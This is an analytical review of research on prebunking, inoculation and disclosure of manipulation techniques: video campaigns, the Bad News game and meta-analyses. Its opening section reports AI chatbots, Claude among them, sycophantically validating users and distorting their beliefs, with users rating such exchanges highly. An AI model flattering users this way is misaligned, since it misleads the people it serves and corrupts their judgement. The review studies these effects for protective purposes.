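# Does Publicising AI Manipulation Techniques Help Audiences Resist Them?

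## How disclosure could protect audiences or help manipulators

AI systems can manipulate people by arguing them into a view, flattering them, fitting adverts to their traits, or producing false articles and videos. Propagandists and fraudsters do some of this deliberately, but some is a by-product of how developers build the systems. One example is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate its user even when the user is wrong. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarises an analysis in which Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, and sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism. Users rated the riskier exchanges more highly than the others, so their ratings are a poor way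 to detect the risk.

A researcher running an experiment, a company studying its own logs or a government tracing a foreign campaign may learn how an AI system manipulates people, and must then decide what to publish. People who know about a technique may resist it, but manipulators who had not thought of it, or had tried it and failed, may learn it from the same publication. If nothing is published, manipulators who already know the technique go on using it on people who are unaware of it.

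Someone who discovers a manipulation technique can usually stop at any of five levels of disclosure. They are shown here for a harmless case, a chatbot that flatters people about their business ideas.

| Level of disclosure | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| That the technique exists | Some chatbots praise business ideas whatever their quality. |
| How it works in general | Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users like praise, so training favours praise. |
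| An example | A user proposes an umbrella shop in a desert town, and the chatbot calls the plan visionary. |
| Detailed methods | The instructions, training data and scoring that made one chatbot flatter more, with results for each variant. |
| Working tools | The flattering chatbot itself, ready to download. |

It seems that audiences need only the information in the first three rows, while manipulators would most want the last two. People can notice that a chatbot is flattering them without knowing how to build one. But this is a guess about how much disclosure protects audiences and how much it helps attackers, and psychologists have studied only the protection at any length.

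### Inoculation

Much of today's prebunking (messages that prepare people for misleading content before they meet it) builds on the work of the psychologist William McGuire. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) focused on beliefs that people hold confidently but defend badly because they have never heard anyone attack them. He compared these people to someone raised in a germ-free environment. A weakened virus would stimulate that person's defences, and he expected a weakened argument against a belief to help people defend it in the same way.

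An inoculation in this sense has a threat, a weakened example and a refutation. The threat is the reader's realisation that their belief is open to attack, which can come from an explicit warning or just from seeing a counterargument. The example is a counterargument too weak to change the reader's mind, and the refutation explains what is wrong with it.

McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois short messages about health beliefs that nearly all of them held, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. An inoculating message might raise the objection that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and then rebut it. To hide his purpose, he told the students he was developing a test of analytic thinking. Belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale when students read nothing on the topic, and 9.94 when they read only an attack. When students first read a refutation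 of the arguments used in the attack, belief averaged 12.16. When the refutation covered different arguments, belief averaged 9.96, about the same as with no refutation.

That last number matters because a manipulator can always switch arguments. McGuire had some reason to think it too pessimistic. In two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, the refutation did protect against new arguments. He suspected that people need time to work out a case for something they have never had to defend. He also warned that the results might differ for beliefs people already know to be controversial.

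*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands and found the same basic effect. Students read the attack two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those given no defence, and 2.40 among those who had read only arguments in favour of the belief. On one of the two topics, the value of antibiotics, inoculation had no statistically significant advantage over no defence.

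Refuting claims one at a time is slow when false claims are easy to produce. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes a shift from countering single claims to countering the techniques behind them, including emotional language, conspiratorial reasoning and the impersonation of experts. The weakened example shown to audiences then illustrates a technique, and it can be quite silly. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes an Instagram campaign on fearmongering that used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". A propagandist would probably learn little from this example.

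Technique training may not be a form of inoculation. Fransen and colleagues think it works through a different process. McGuire's treatment strengthened a belief people already held by making them think of reasons for it. Technique training teaches people to spot manipulation in general, but a person can know that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. The objection seems right at least in that the evidence for McGuire's method does not automatically apply to technique training, which needs its own trials.

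Applying inoculation to chatbots requires an even larger extrapolation. Komissarov proposes inoculating people against sycophancy by letting them experience AI failures when the stakes are low before they encounter them when the stakes are high, but describes the idea as untested. A flattering chatbot has no hostile intent, since its developers optimised it for users' approval, and the learner has no settled belief to defend. The learner has to learn to judge when to trust the answer, and a short video may not be enough to teach that skill.

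### Forewarning and persuasion knowledge

Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade them, with or without saying how. It warns people of the threat but doesn't give them a refuted example. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the experiments on forewarning and excluded inoculation studies, because those also give people arguments. In 17 comparisons, people who received a warning and then the message were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received only the message. The effect is modest and seems to depend on how much people care about the topic. In one of the experiments (Petty and Cacioppo, 1979), the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations among people with a stake in the topic and by only 0.17 among the rest.

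Warnings can also move people towards the persuader's position before they receive the message. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at that point, the average shift was 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was large when the warning named an expert source (0.71) and absent when it named a peer. Wood and Quinn explain this as face-saving, since someone who expects to lose the argument can avoid looking gullible by agreeing early. The shift does not seem to last once the message arrives. Still, a disclosure that presents an AI system as almost irresistible resembles the warnings that produced the most early agreement, so it might be better to explain how the technique works than to stress how powerful it is.

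The persuasion knowledge model comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people develop and use knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics, and of ways to cope with them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about why marketers use them. Persuasion knowledge is something the audience already has, whereas forewarning and inoculation are done by a communicator. A disclosure may add to this knowledge or bring it to mind.

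Disclosing a persuasion tactic can raise trust as well as lower it. The model is usually taken to mean that recognising a persuader's intent creates resistance. For example, a shop assistant's compliment may seem less sincere once the customer recognises it as a sales technique. But Isaac and Grayson point out in *Priming Skepticism* that the original idea also included tactics that people trust and believe, so calling knowledge of tactics to mind need not make people more sceptical. Their *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which doing so led to greater credibility. A shopper who recognises a money-back guarantee as a selling tactic, for instance, may sensibly think better of the seller.

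### Four outcomes that studies measure

Suppose the umbrella shop's prospective owner has read a warning about flattering chatbots. She may recognise the flattery and trust the chatbot less. Her opinion of her plan may rise less than it otherwise would have, and she may decline to sign the lease. Researchers measure all four effects: recognising a technique, distrusting a source, changing one's attitude less, and behaving differently. Any of them can occur without the others.

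Recognition is the easiest outcome to test but the least direct measure of whether people resist manipulation. In the Instagram campaign, van der Linden and colleagues could ask each user only one two-option question, and they call identification just one first step towards resistance. They had no credibility ratings. They did measure behaviour by counting clicks on a link to learn more, but a click shows curiosity and is little evidence of whether a false headline would have fooled that user.

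In McGuire's experiment, messages that only supported a belief raised it to 13.48, the highest level recorded. But they gave less protection than any other defence he tried, and belief fell to about 10.5 after an attack. Measuring belief only before the attack would have made the least protective treatment look like the best.

### Discernment and response bias

A further difficulty is that people can distrust everything, whether true or false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that researchers should test people on both true and false content and compare the results. Discernment, the ability to tell reliable content from unreliable content, is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call everything true, or everything false, whatever its quality. *Spotting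 false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgements, measures this bias by subtracting people's error on false news from their error on true news. A positive result means they err towards scepticism.

Suppose that before training, people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. The table shows two possible results of the training, with invented figures.

| | Believe true | Believe false | Discernment | Scepticism bias |
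|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 30 points | −10 points |
| After: better discernment | 70% | 25% | 45 points | +5 points |
| After: only more distrust | 55% | 25% | 30 points | +20 points |

The two results would look equally successful in a study that tested only false headlines, since belief in falsehoods fell by 15 points both times. In the last row, though, people believe headlines less overall and have become no better at telling true ones from false ones.

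People who come to distrust all news are also worse off, because most of the news they see is true. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 headlines, 960 true and 40 false, people would misjudge 304 before training: they would doubt 288 true ones and believe 16 false ones. Training that improved discernment would reduce the total to 298, while training that caused blanket distrust would raise it to 442. Guay and colleagues therefore warn that a treatment that looks effective on false items alone can do more harm than good. Improved discernment prevents only six errors in this example, so where falsehoods are rare, the benefit of spotting them has to come from how damaging each one is.

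The choice of formula makes a small difference. By ratio, the distrustful group has improved, since it now believes true headlines 2.2 times as often as false ones, up from 1.75 times. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating skill from habit in yes-or-no judgements, agrees more closely with the simple gap. Its measure of skill, d′, converts both percentages into positions on a normal curve and takes the difference. It rises from 0.78 to 1.20 in the good case, but only to 0.80 in the other. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* to re-analyse 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people generally more sceptical, though the finding for games is still disputed.

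### Attacker uplift and a break-even rule

Disclosure can also create attacker uplift, which is the ability to manipulate that attackers gain beyond what they would have had anyway. Telling the world that flattery is persuasive gives fraudsters nothing, because they already know it. A tested recipe may help an amateur a fair amount, but it may give very little to a state agency that has run its own trials. Uplift also depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness after it is disclosed. Vendors can often patch software flaws, but some researchers hold that AI research is different in this respect. Another fear is that publicising a covert campaign spreads its message.

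A simple rule puts both sides together. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Set the total effect of manipulation before a disclosure at 1. The disclosure reaches a share r of the audience and cuts manipulation's effect on those people by a share p, so the average effect falls to 1 − rp. It also raises the total force of manipulation by a share u. Disclosure pays when

(1 + u)(1 − rp) < 1, which is the same as u < rp / (1 − rp).

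If a campaign reaches a fifth of the audience (r = 0.2) and halves the effect of manipulation on those people (p = 0.5), then rp is 0.1 and u must stay under about 11%. With the same protection but a reach of 2%, the limit on u falls to about 1%, so a disclosure that few people see has to be nearly useless to attackers.

The rule overstates the benefit of disclosure in some respects. It treats protection as permanent, but the effects of inoculation often wear off while the method remains public. If p fades from 0.5 to 0.25, the ceiling in the first example falls from 11% to about 5%. The rule also omits the harm from misplaced distrust. If d is that harm, in the same units, the condition becomes (1 + u)(1 − rp) + d < 1. With r and p as before and an uplift of 5%, disclosure does net harm if d is above 0.055.

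Disclosure can also leave some people worse off even when it reduces manipulation overall. In that example, before counting any harm from distrust, the overall effect of manipulation falls by 5.5%, but it rises by 5% for the four-fifths of people whom the campaign never reached.

p is easier to estimate than u, provided the estimate is based on attitudes or behaviour rather than a recognition quiz. Estimating u would require comparing attackers who had the disclosure with attackers who did not, and the experiments described so far tested only audiences.

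## Short prebunking videos on YouTube and Instagram

The largest tests of training people to spot manipulation techniques have used short video adverts, and Jigsaw, a research unit of Google, helped make most of the adverts. Adverts are cheap and reach people who would never sign up for a course. But viewers can skip them, and platforms usually let researchers ask each viewer only one question afterwards, which makes it hard to measure what people learned.

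These campaigns follow the model of *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), for which Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five animated videos of about a minute and a half. Each covers one technique: emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The video on incoherence opens with a warning that misinformation is coming. It then names the technique, which is to use arguments that cannot all be true, explains what is wrong with it, and gives a harmless example from the animated comedy *Family Guy*. The researchers used only non-political examples so that viewers would not suspect a partisan motive and become defensive.

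The videos therefore explain how a technique works and give an example, but they contain no detailed methods or tools. Propagandists were blaming scapegoats and offering false choices long before such videos existed, so the videos probably give attackers almost no extra help, though none of the trials in this section measured this. The benefit to audiences is harder to assess.

### One question within a day

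Roozenbeek and colleagues began with six laboratory experiments on 6,464 Americans. Participants watched one of the videos or a film about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version, and participants saw one at random. The videos helped people tell the two versions apart. Across the five main experiments, the average gain was 0.50 standard deviations when participants judged whether a post used the technique, 0.21 when they judged whether it was trustworthy and 0.17 when they rated whether they would share it. The effect on trust was less than half the effect on recognition, even though participants rated the posts minutes after the video and the posts were written to display the technique.

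The researchers then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube adverts aimed at American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. About 5.4 million people received an advert, and 967,347 watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube offered a random 30% of those viewers one multiple-choice question about which technique, if any, a headline contained. The question was answered by 11,432 viewers and by 11,200 similar users who had not seen the adverts.

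Viewers did about 5% better. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions. Before the trial, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would count as meaningful. In an article for general readers, *‘Prebunking’ on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lewandowsky (2022) described the gain as 5–10%, which is a little generous because the average was at the bottom of that range.

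The effect also varied widely between the six headlines. It was 0.21 for one that presented better schools and less crime as alternatives, and 0.01 for "What this airline did for its passengers will make you tear up". All six headlines contained a technique, so a viewer who had started to see emotional language everywhere would also have scored better.

The campaign's reach was far larger than its measured effect. If the 5% gain held for everyone who watched 30 seconds, about 48,000 people could name a technique they would otherwise have missed, or 0.9% of those who received the advert. At five cents a view, the campaign spent about a dollar for each of these people. That is cheap, but the effect is small enough to matter for the break-even rule, because rp would be about 0.009 even if every extra correct answer meant complete protection from manipulation. If attackers gained almost no uplift,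 the campaign would still do good on balance, but a small amount of misplaced distrust could cancel the benefit.

### Who answered the Instagram quiz

Van der Linden and colleagues reported a much larger gain from the Instagram campaign on fearmongering. They cut the lesson to 19 seconds and, in February 2025, placed it among the Stories of 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, they showed users an invented headline and asked whether "fearmongering" or "false dilemma" described it. Of the 403 people who answered after seeing the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of a control group of the same size, a difference of 21 percentage points.

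The treatment and control groups differed in more than whether they had seen the video. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month, with people born in April, July or October as the control group. This is a reasonable substitute for random assignment. But only treatment-group users who had watched at least half of the video could take the quiz, and 45,285 users, or 12%, had done so, while the control group had no such filter. The study therefore compared people willing to watch an advert about manipulation with young British users in general.

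About 0.85% of the video's viewers answered the quiz, against 0.34% of the control group. Viewers also clicked on a link to learn more 0.31% of the times the quiz appeared, against 0.11% for the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues read the clicks as a sign that inoculation can change behaviour. They may be right, but people who watch half of an advert are probably also more likely to answer a quiz and click on a link.

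The same problem affects the follow-up five months later, when the researchers polled both groups again and probably reached mostly different individuals. Of 244 treated users, 66.4% answered correctly, against 44.0% of 432 controls. This 22-point gap may reflect a difference in the kind of people in each group rather than lasting learning, because such a difference would not fade, whereas the effects of similar videos do fade in laboratory experiments.

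A single headline with two possible answers can show very little. The control group chose correctly less than half the time, so something must have drawn people to the wrong answer. Perhaps "false dilemma" appealed to them because it contains the word "false" and the headline looked untrue. Someone who remembered only that the advert had been about fear could have picked the right label without judging the headline any better. The YouTube trial also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of headline. It would have found no effect if it had used only the airline headline, and more than double its average effect if it had used only the one about schools and crime.

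Even if the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone who received the advert would be about 2.6 points, assuming the 88% who watched less than half of it learned nothing. That average is closer to the YouTube result than the headline figure is.

Jigsaw paid for the Instagram trial and helped plan it. Three of the five authors work for Reality Team, the American non-profit that helped design the campaign, and the other two have received research money from Jigsaw. Google has an obvious interest in a remedy that uses adverts and leaves its recommendation algorithms alone. These ties do not make the numbers wrong, and researchers with the same ties have also published disappointing results. But they are a good reason to want a trial by an independent team that also quizzes people who scrolled past the video.

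### Election videos in 12 EU countries

Jigsaw, Google and the non-profit organisation Moonshot ran a much bigger campaign before the EU elections of June 2024. Its three videos dealt with scapegoating, decontextualisation (leaving out context so that information misleads) and discrediting (attacking a person's character to undermine what they say). *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Google's surveys on the platform found an average improvement of 1.53%. If that held for everyone the campaign reached, about 1.8 million more people could answer a question correctly.

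Three months after the elections, Biddlestone and colleagues tested the videos on 19,735 people in 12 countries, all aged 45 or over. Participants watched either one of the videos or, as a control, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then judged a mixture of manipulative and harmless posts. One scapegoating post blamed teenagers' online shopping for the failure of local businesses, and its harmless counterpart gave a statistic about shopping addiction. The table shows the effects of the 50-second versions in standard deviations. A minus sign means viewers did worse than the control group.

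| Outcome | Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the technique in manipulative posts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Recognising that harmless posts use no technique | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than harmless ones | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Preferring to share harmless posts | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Viewers became better at identifying techniques that were present, but they also saw techniques that weren't there. Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report that "technique discernment" improved by 0.20 to 0.38, apparently because false alarms raise the score in their formula. They take the share of manipulative posts that people label correctly and subtract the share of harmless posts that people correctly leave unlabelled. Someone who called every post scapegoating would therefore get the highest possible score,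 and someone who made no mistakes would get zero.

The scapegoating results look more modest when roughly converted into percentages. Viewers named the technique about 14 points more often in posts that used it, but correctly judged harmless posts about 8 points less often. Discernment in this report's sense, which subtracts false alarms, rose by about 6 points. In a feed of 960 harmless posts and 40 scapegoating ones, viewers would catch five or six more scapegoating posts and mislabel about 74 more harmless ones.

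However, a wrong label in a quiz may do little harm. When participants rated how manipulative the harmless posts were, the videos made no significant difference to the ratings. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wrong answers in the multiple-choice test confused people, or that viewers applied a new lesson too widely. Researchers have argued for years, mostly over a game called Bad News, about whether prebunking makes people more discerning or just more suspicious.

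The results for sharing were also mixed. All three videos made people more willing to share harmless posts, which accounts for most of the improvement in the table. Only the decontextualisation video made them less willing to share manipulative posts, and by a tiny amount (0.04). The scapegoating video made people slightly more willing to share scapegoating posts.

The trial shows that people over 45 can learn something from these videos, but it had no participants under 45, so it cannot show whether older people learn less than younger people. Age made little difference within the sample, though the 20-second video on discrediting helped only the younger people in it rate manipulative posts as more manipulative. Biddlestone and colleagues note that the effects were generally weaker than in a Hungarian study that tested the same videos on all age groups.

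Results varied more between countries. Ratings of manipulativeness became more accurate in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland, but showed no clear improvement in the other seven countries. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because most national samples were too small to reliably detect effects of around 0.1. The scapegoating video appeared to help only people with at least a moderate level of education, but this result is hard to interpret because it relies on the faulty discernment score.

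The survey also suggests that people remember little of a large campaign. About 62% of participants lived in the five countries where the adverts had run, but only about 3% of those asked remembered seeing the video or another from the campaign. Those who did remember were more confident of spotting manipulation but tended to be worse at it. They may just be people who tend to say yes to survey questions. Still, the results give no sign that the campaign produced a group of skilled viewers.

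### Decay and boosters

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month after training. In their largest booster experiment, participants watched a 30-second version of the video on emotional language. Immediately afterwards, they were 0.30 standard deviations better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, and after 29 days they were still 0.23 better.

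The effect faded slowly, but everyone in the experiment had also taken the test on the first day, and that practice may have helped them remember the lesson. In an earlier experiment that tested separate groups at different times, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two weeks. People who see an advert usually don't take a test afterwards, so the faster decay is probably the better guide to how long a campaign's effect lasts.

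Some participants in the booster experiment watched another video nine days after the first. The gains below are after 29 days, compared with people who had no training.

| Second video | Gain after 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 |
| Warning about manipulation, with no explanation of the technique | 0.26 |
| The original video again | 0.25 |
| Explanation of the technique, with no warning | 0.44 |

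The warning added almost nothing and did not make people more motivated to resist. Across the experiments, memory of the lesson predicted lasting protection better than motivation did. This fits the earlier evidence that explaining a technique is better than stressing its danger. The ranking of the boosters is tentative, because 60% of participants dropped out before the end and the researchers present it as a description rather than a test. But it seems clear that a campaign would have to repeat its lesson, and pay for it again, to keep up the protection.

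### Recognising a technique and resisting it

Apart from counting clicks, the field trials described so far measured only whether people could recognise a manipulation technique when asked. People scrolling through a feed have to notice the technique without a prompt.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested this directly. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one partway through. The researchers then recorded how long people looked at each post and whether they liked or shared it. When the feed contained real tweets, the video had almost no effect on how people responded to emotional posts. It also made no difference to sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used several techniques.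 The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when every post in the feed came from the set written to test emotional language.

The null result for real tweets is weaker evidence than it looks, because an emotional tweet need not be manipulative, and a well-trained viewer might rightly share it. The experiment with several techniques is harder to dismiss, because it used posts from the 2022 laboratory studies, in which people recognised emotional manipulation when asked. It seems that viewers learned the skill but did not use it unprompted.

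Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested the same video on Twitter. They identified 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, and assigned some to the video and the rest to a control film. They found no meaningful change in the emotional tone of people's tweets or in their links to unreliable news sites. In the pilot, 0.47% of tweets with links pointed to such sites in both groups.

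However, this trial had little chance of detecting an effect. Twitter showed the adverts to only about 30% of the accounts, and about a quarter of those users watched, so at most 7.5% of the sample saw the video, and the researchers could not identify those users. If the video had cut unreliable links by a tenth among the people who watched it, the whole group's rate would have fallen only from 0.470% to 0.466%. The researchers treat the result as a failure to deliver the treatment, not as evidence that the video has no effect.

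They also give a reason to expect little change in sharing, even from a well-run campaign. Most people who share misinformation seem to do so out of habit or political loyalty rather than by accident. Someone who shares a frightening headline because it hurts the other party may already know that it is fearmongering. A video that teaches people to recognise manipulation could still protect those who read such posts without sharing them, but counting shares would not detect that.

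Some evidence is more favourable. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts in a simulated feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts, and worked better than tagging them as false. In *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, viewers of inoculation videos became more willing to be vaccinated, whether the video explained rhetorical techniques, corrected facts or did both. Willingness to be vaccinated is closer to what health campaigns try to change than a score on a recognition quiz. But the gain may not have come from resistance to manipulation, because a video against vaccine myths may also persuade people by making vaccines look good.

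The clearest evidence of resistance comes from a written message rather than a video. In one experiment, Maertens and colleagues showed people a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the causes of climate change. People who had no preparation lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%. Those who had first read a message stating the consensus and warning them about misinformation raised theirs from 85% to 92%. A smaller advantage seemed to remain after 29 days, although a Bayesian analysis found only weak support for it. These readers resisted actual misinformation, but the message had prepared them for that particular subject. The technique videos are meant to protect people more broadly, but nobody has shown that protection as directly.

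### Chatbots that argue with facts

What the videos teach applies to fearmongering headlines whether a person or an AI system wrote them. But a chatbot can also persuade by calmly presenting many factual claims, and recognising fearmongering, scapegoating or false dichotomies helps little against that. For example, a chatbot could defend the umbrella shop in the desert with figures on ultraviolet radiation, tourist numbers and rents. A viewer who had learned everything in the videos could correctly conclude that the message uses none of the techniques and still be persuaded to rent the shop.

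To resist that argument, she would have to check the figures or notice what the chatbot had left out, such as how many tourists already own a parasol. The decontextualisation video comes closest to teaching this. In the 12-country trial, participants identified missing context in only 36% of the posts that used it, compared with 53% for scapegoating and 58% for discrediting. Missing context is probably harder to spot because the evidence of manipulation is not in the message. The video helped viewers spot it more often, but also left them less confident that they could.

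Some lessons carried over from one technique to another. For instance, people who watched the decontextualisation video also became better at rating scapegoating and discrediting posts. But those were short posts in a survey about manipulation, whereas a conversation with a chatbot can last for many turns, and the chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. None of these trials had viewers talk to a chatbot after the video, so they provide no direct evidence that a short video helps people resist one. A video could even do harm if viewers came to treat a calm tone as a sign of honesty. A trial could check for this by including calm but misleading messages among its test items.

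## The Bad News game and the dispute over discernment

Bad News, a free browser game that Roozenbeek and van der Linden designed, has players practise manipulation themselves instead of just watching an explanation of it, as they would in the prebunking videos. Players try to attract as many followers as possible without losing all credibility, and they earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. They choose between ready-made fake stories, and the game steers anyone who tries to behave honestly back towards deceit. It takes about 15 minutes, and more than a million people have played it. The World Health Organization supports Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation that works in almost the same way.

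*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive inoculation, in which people read a refutation that someone else wrote, from active inoculation, in which they come up with their own. The case for practice over instruction rests on the idea that active inoculation protects people better. A passive lesson on the flattering chatbot might explain why it praises the umbrella shop, while an active one would have the learner write the praise and see which compliments work. There is little evidence that active inoculation works better. When Lu and colleagues pooled the research on inoculation, passive treatments did better on some outcomes. However, the researchers counted videos as active, so their comparison is weak evidence about games in particular.

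Bad News openly teaches people to spread disinformation, so an obvious worry is that it helps attackers. But a player learns little more than the names of six old techniques and some examples of each. The game doesn't show anyone how to hide a network of fake accounts or find out which stories work on which readers. It discloses about as much as the videos do. Nothing in the research on the game suggests that it has helped a manipulator, but the researchers measured only how players judge news, so they would have missed any such help. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by asking people who had played Bad News and people who had played Tetris to write misleading posts, then seeing whose posts fooled more readers. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to guess that the game gives attackers almost no help.

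### The missing true headlines

In the first large study of the game, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing. They lowered their ratings of the three false headlines and hardly changed their ratings of the two true ones. The study had no control group, so the designers ran another in which 96 people played Bad News and 102 played Tetris. The Bad News players lowered their ratings of 18 false headlines by more than the Tetris players did, and the designers saw this as clear evidence for the game. Participants had also rated three true headlines, but the published paper left them out.

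In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed raw data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, including the ratings of true headlines as well as false ones. They used receiver operating characteristic curves, a tool from signal detection theory. The method treats each point on the rating scale in turn as the dividing line between "true" and "false", and plots the share of true headlines rated at or above that line against the share of false ones. The area under the curve is the chance that someone rates a random true headline above a random false one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. If someone only becomes more suspicious of everything, they move along the same curve and the area doesn't change.

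In the Tetris study, the area rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played Bad News and from 0.70 to 0.71 among those who played Tetris. Neither change was statistically significant. The Bad News players became more suspicious of both true and false headlines. Across all five papers, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played either game and by 0.09 in the control groups. The shift towards answering "false" was 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

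The title of the reanalysis overstates its evidence on discernment. The estimated benefit over the control groups is 0.08, but the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both no effect and a gain as large as many in the video experiments. The evidence that the game increases suspicion is stronger.

The first study of the game did show a small gain in discernment, as the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The two true headlines, one of which said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, already had an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 before anyone played. Even if the game made players more suspicious, those who knew these stories from the news had no reason to doubt them. The false headlines, such as one about a salary dispute delaying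 *Game of Thrones*, were much less familiar. In the Tetris study, the true headlines were obscure too, and players' trust in them fell.

### New data from other teams

The reanalysis relied on tests with very few true headlines, so new experiments were needed. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments run by four teams of psychology students in Canada, which used many more true tweets than the Tetris study. All four teams found that the game reduced belief in false tweets. It also reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much.

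The best result for the game came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues found a gain in discernment of 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people. But they all rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the gain may only mean that the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. The area under the curve, which measures discernment, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The trial didn't find harm either, as participants did not become significantly more suspicious.

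It doesn't explain the original Indian result, though. Even participants who saw the headlines in the original order showed no gain, and they should have shown one if the second set had been easier. The new trial was also too small to reliably detect effects much below 0.3, and had only two true headlines in each set and no control group.

Seabrooke and colleagues may also be too quick to dismiss a favourable study of 516 Swedish pupils, whose average area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91. They call the effect negligible because its reported size was 0.06 standard deviations. If the averages are correct, that figure must be too low, because scores between 0 and 1 can't vary enough to make a rise of 0.04 so small. The real effect was probably at least twice as large. A more serious problem is the lack of a control group, since the pupils might have improved without the game.

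The game's designers have had disappointing results too. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2024) predicted that the game would improve discernment and reduce blanket distrust. Seabrooke and colleagues count this study among those in which players became more suspicious but no more discerning. The designers' group later ran an experiment with 2,558 people, in which Bad News alone did not improve discernment. Adding exercises that told players whether their answers were right produced a gain of only 0.06.

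### Four pooled analyses

Four teams have combined many experiments and reached different conclusions. Simchon and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments using signal detection theory, as the critics had asked, and their results are the most favourable to inoculation of the four. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that applied the same theory to 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, supports the critics. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments that have not been tested against each other by linking them through treatments or control groups that the experiments share.

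| Analysis | Coverage | Discernment | General suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No clear gain over control groups | Rose |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 inoculation studies, 12 of them with a discernment score | Rose by 0.20 | Not measured separately, but belief in true information rose by 0.20 |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | Rose | No change |
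| Network meta-analysis | 30 experiments on several kinds of prebunking | No gain from inoculation or media literacy | Rose after both |

The network meta-analysis found that paying people for correct answers was the only intervention that improved discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort, which teaching people about manipulation techniques would not fix. It also found that discernment improved three to four weeks after prebunking. This is odd because the effects of inoculation usually fade, but it may mean only that the experiments with long follow-ups differed from the rest.

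### Why the analyses disagree

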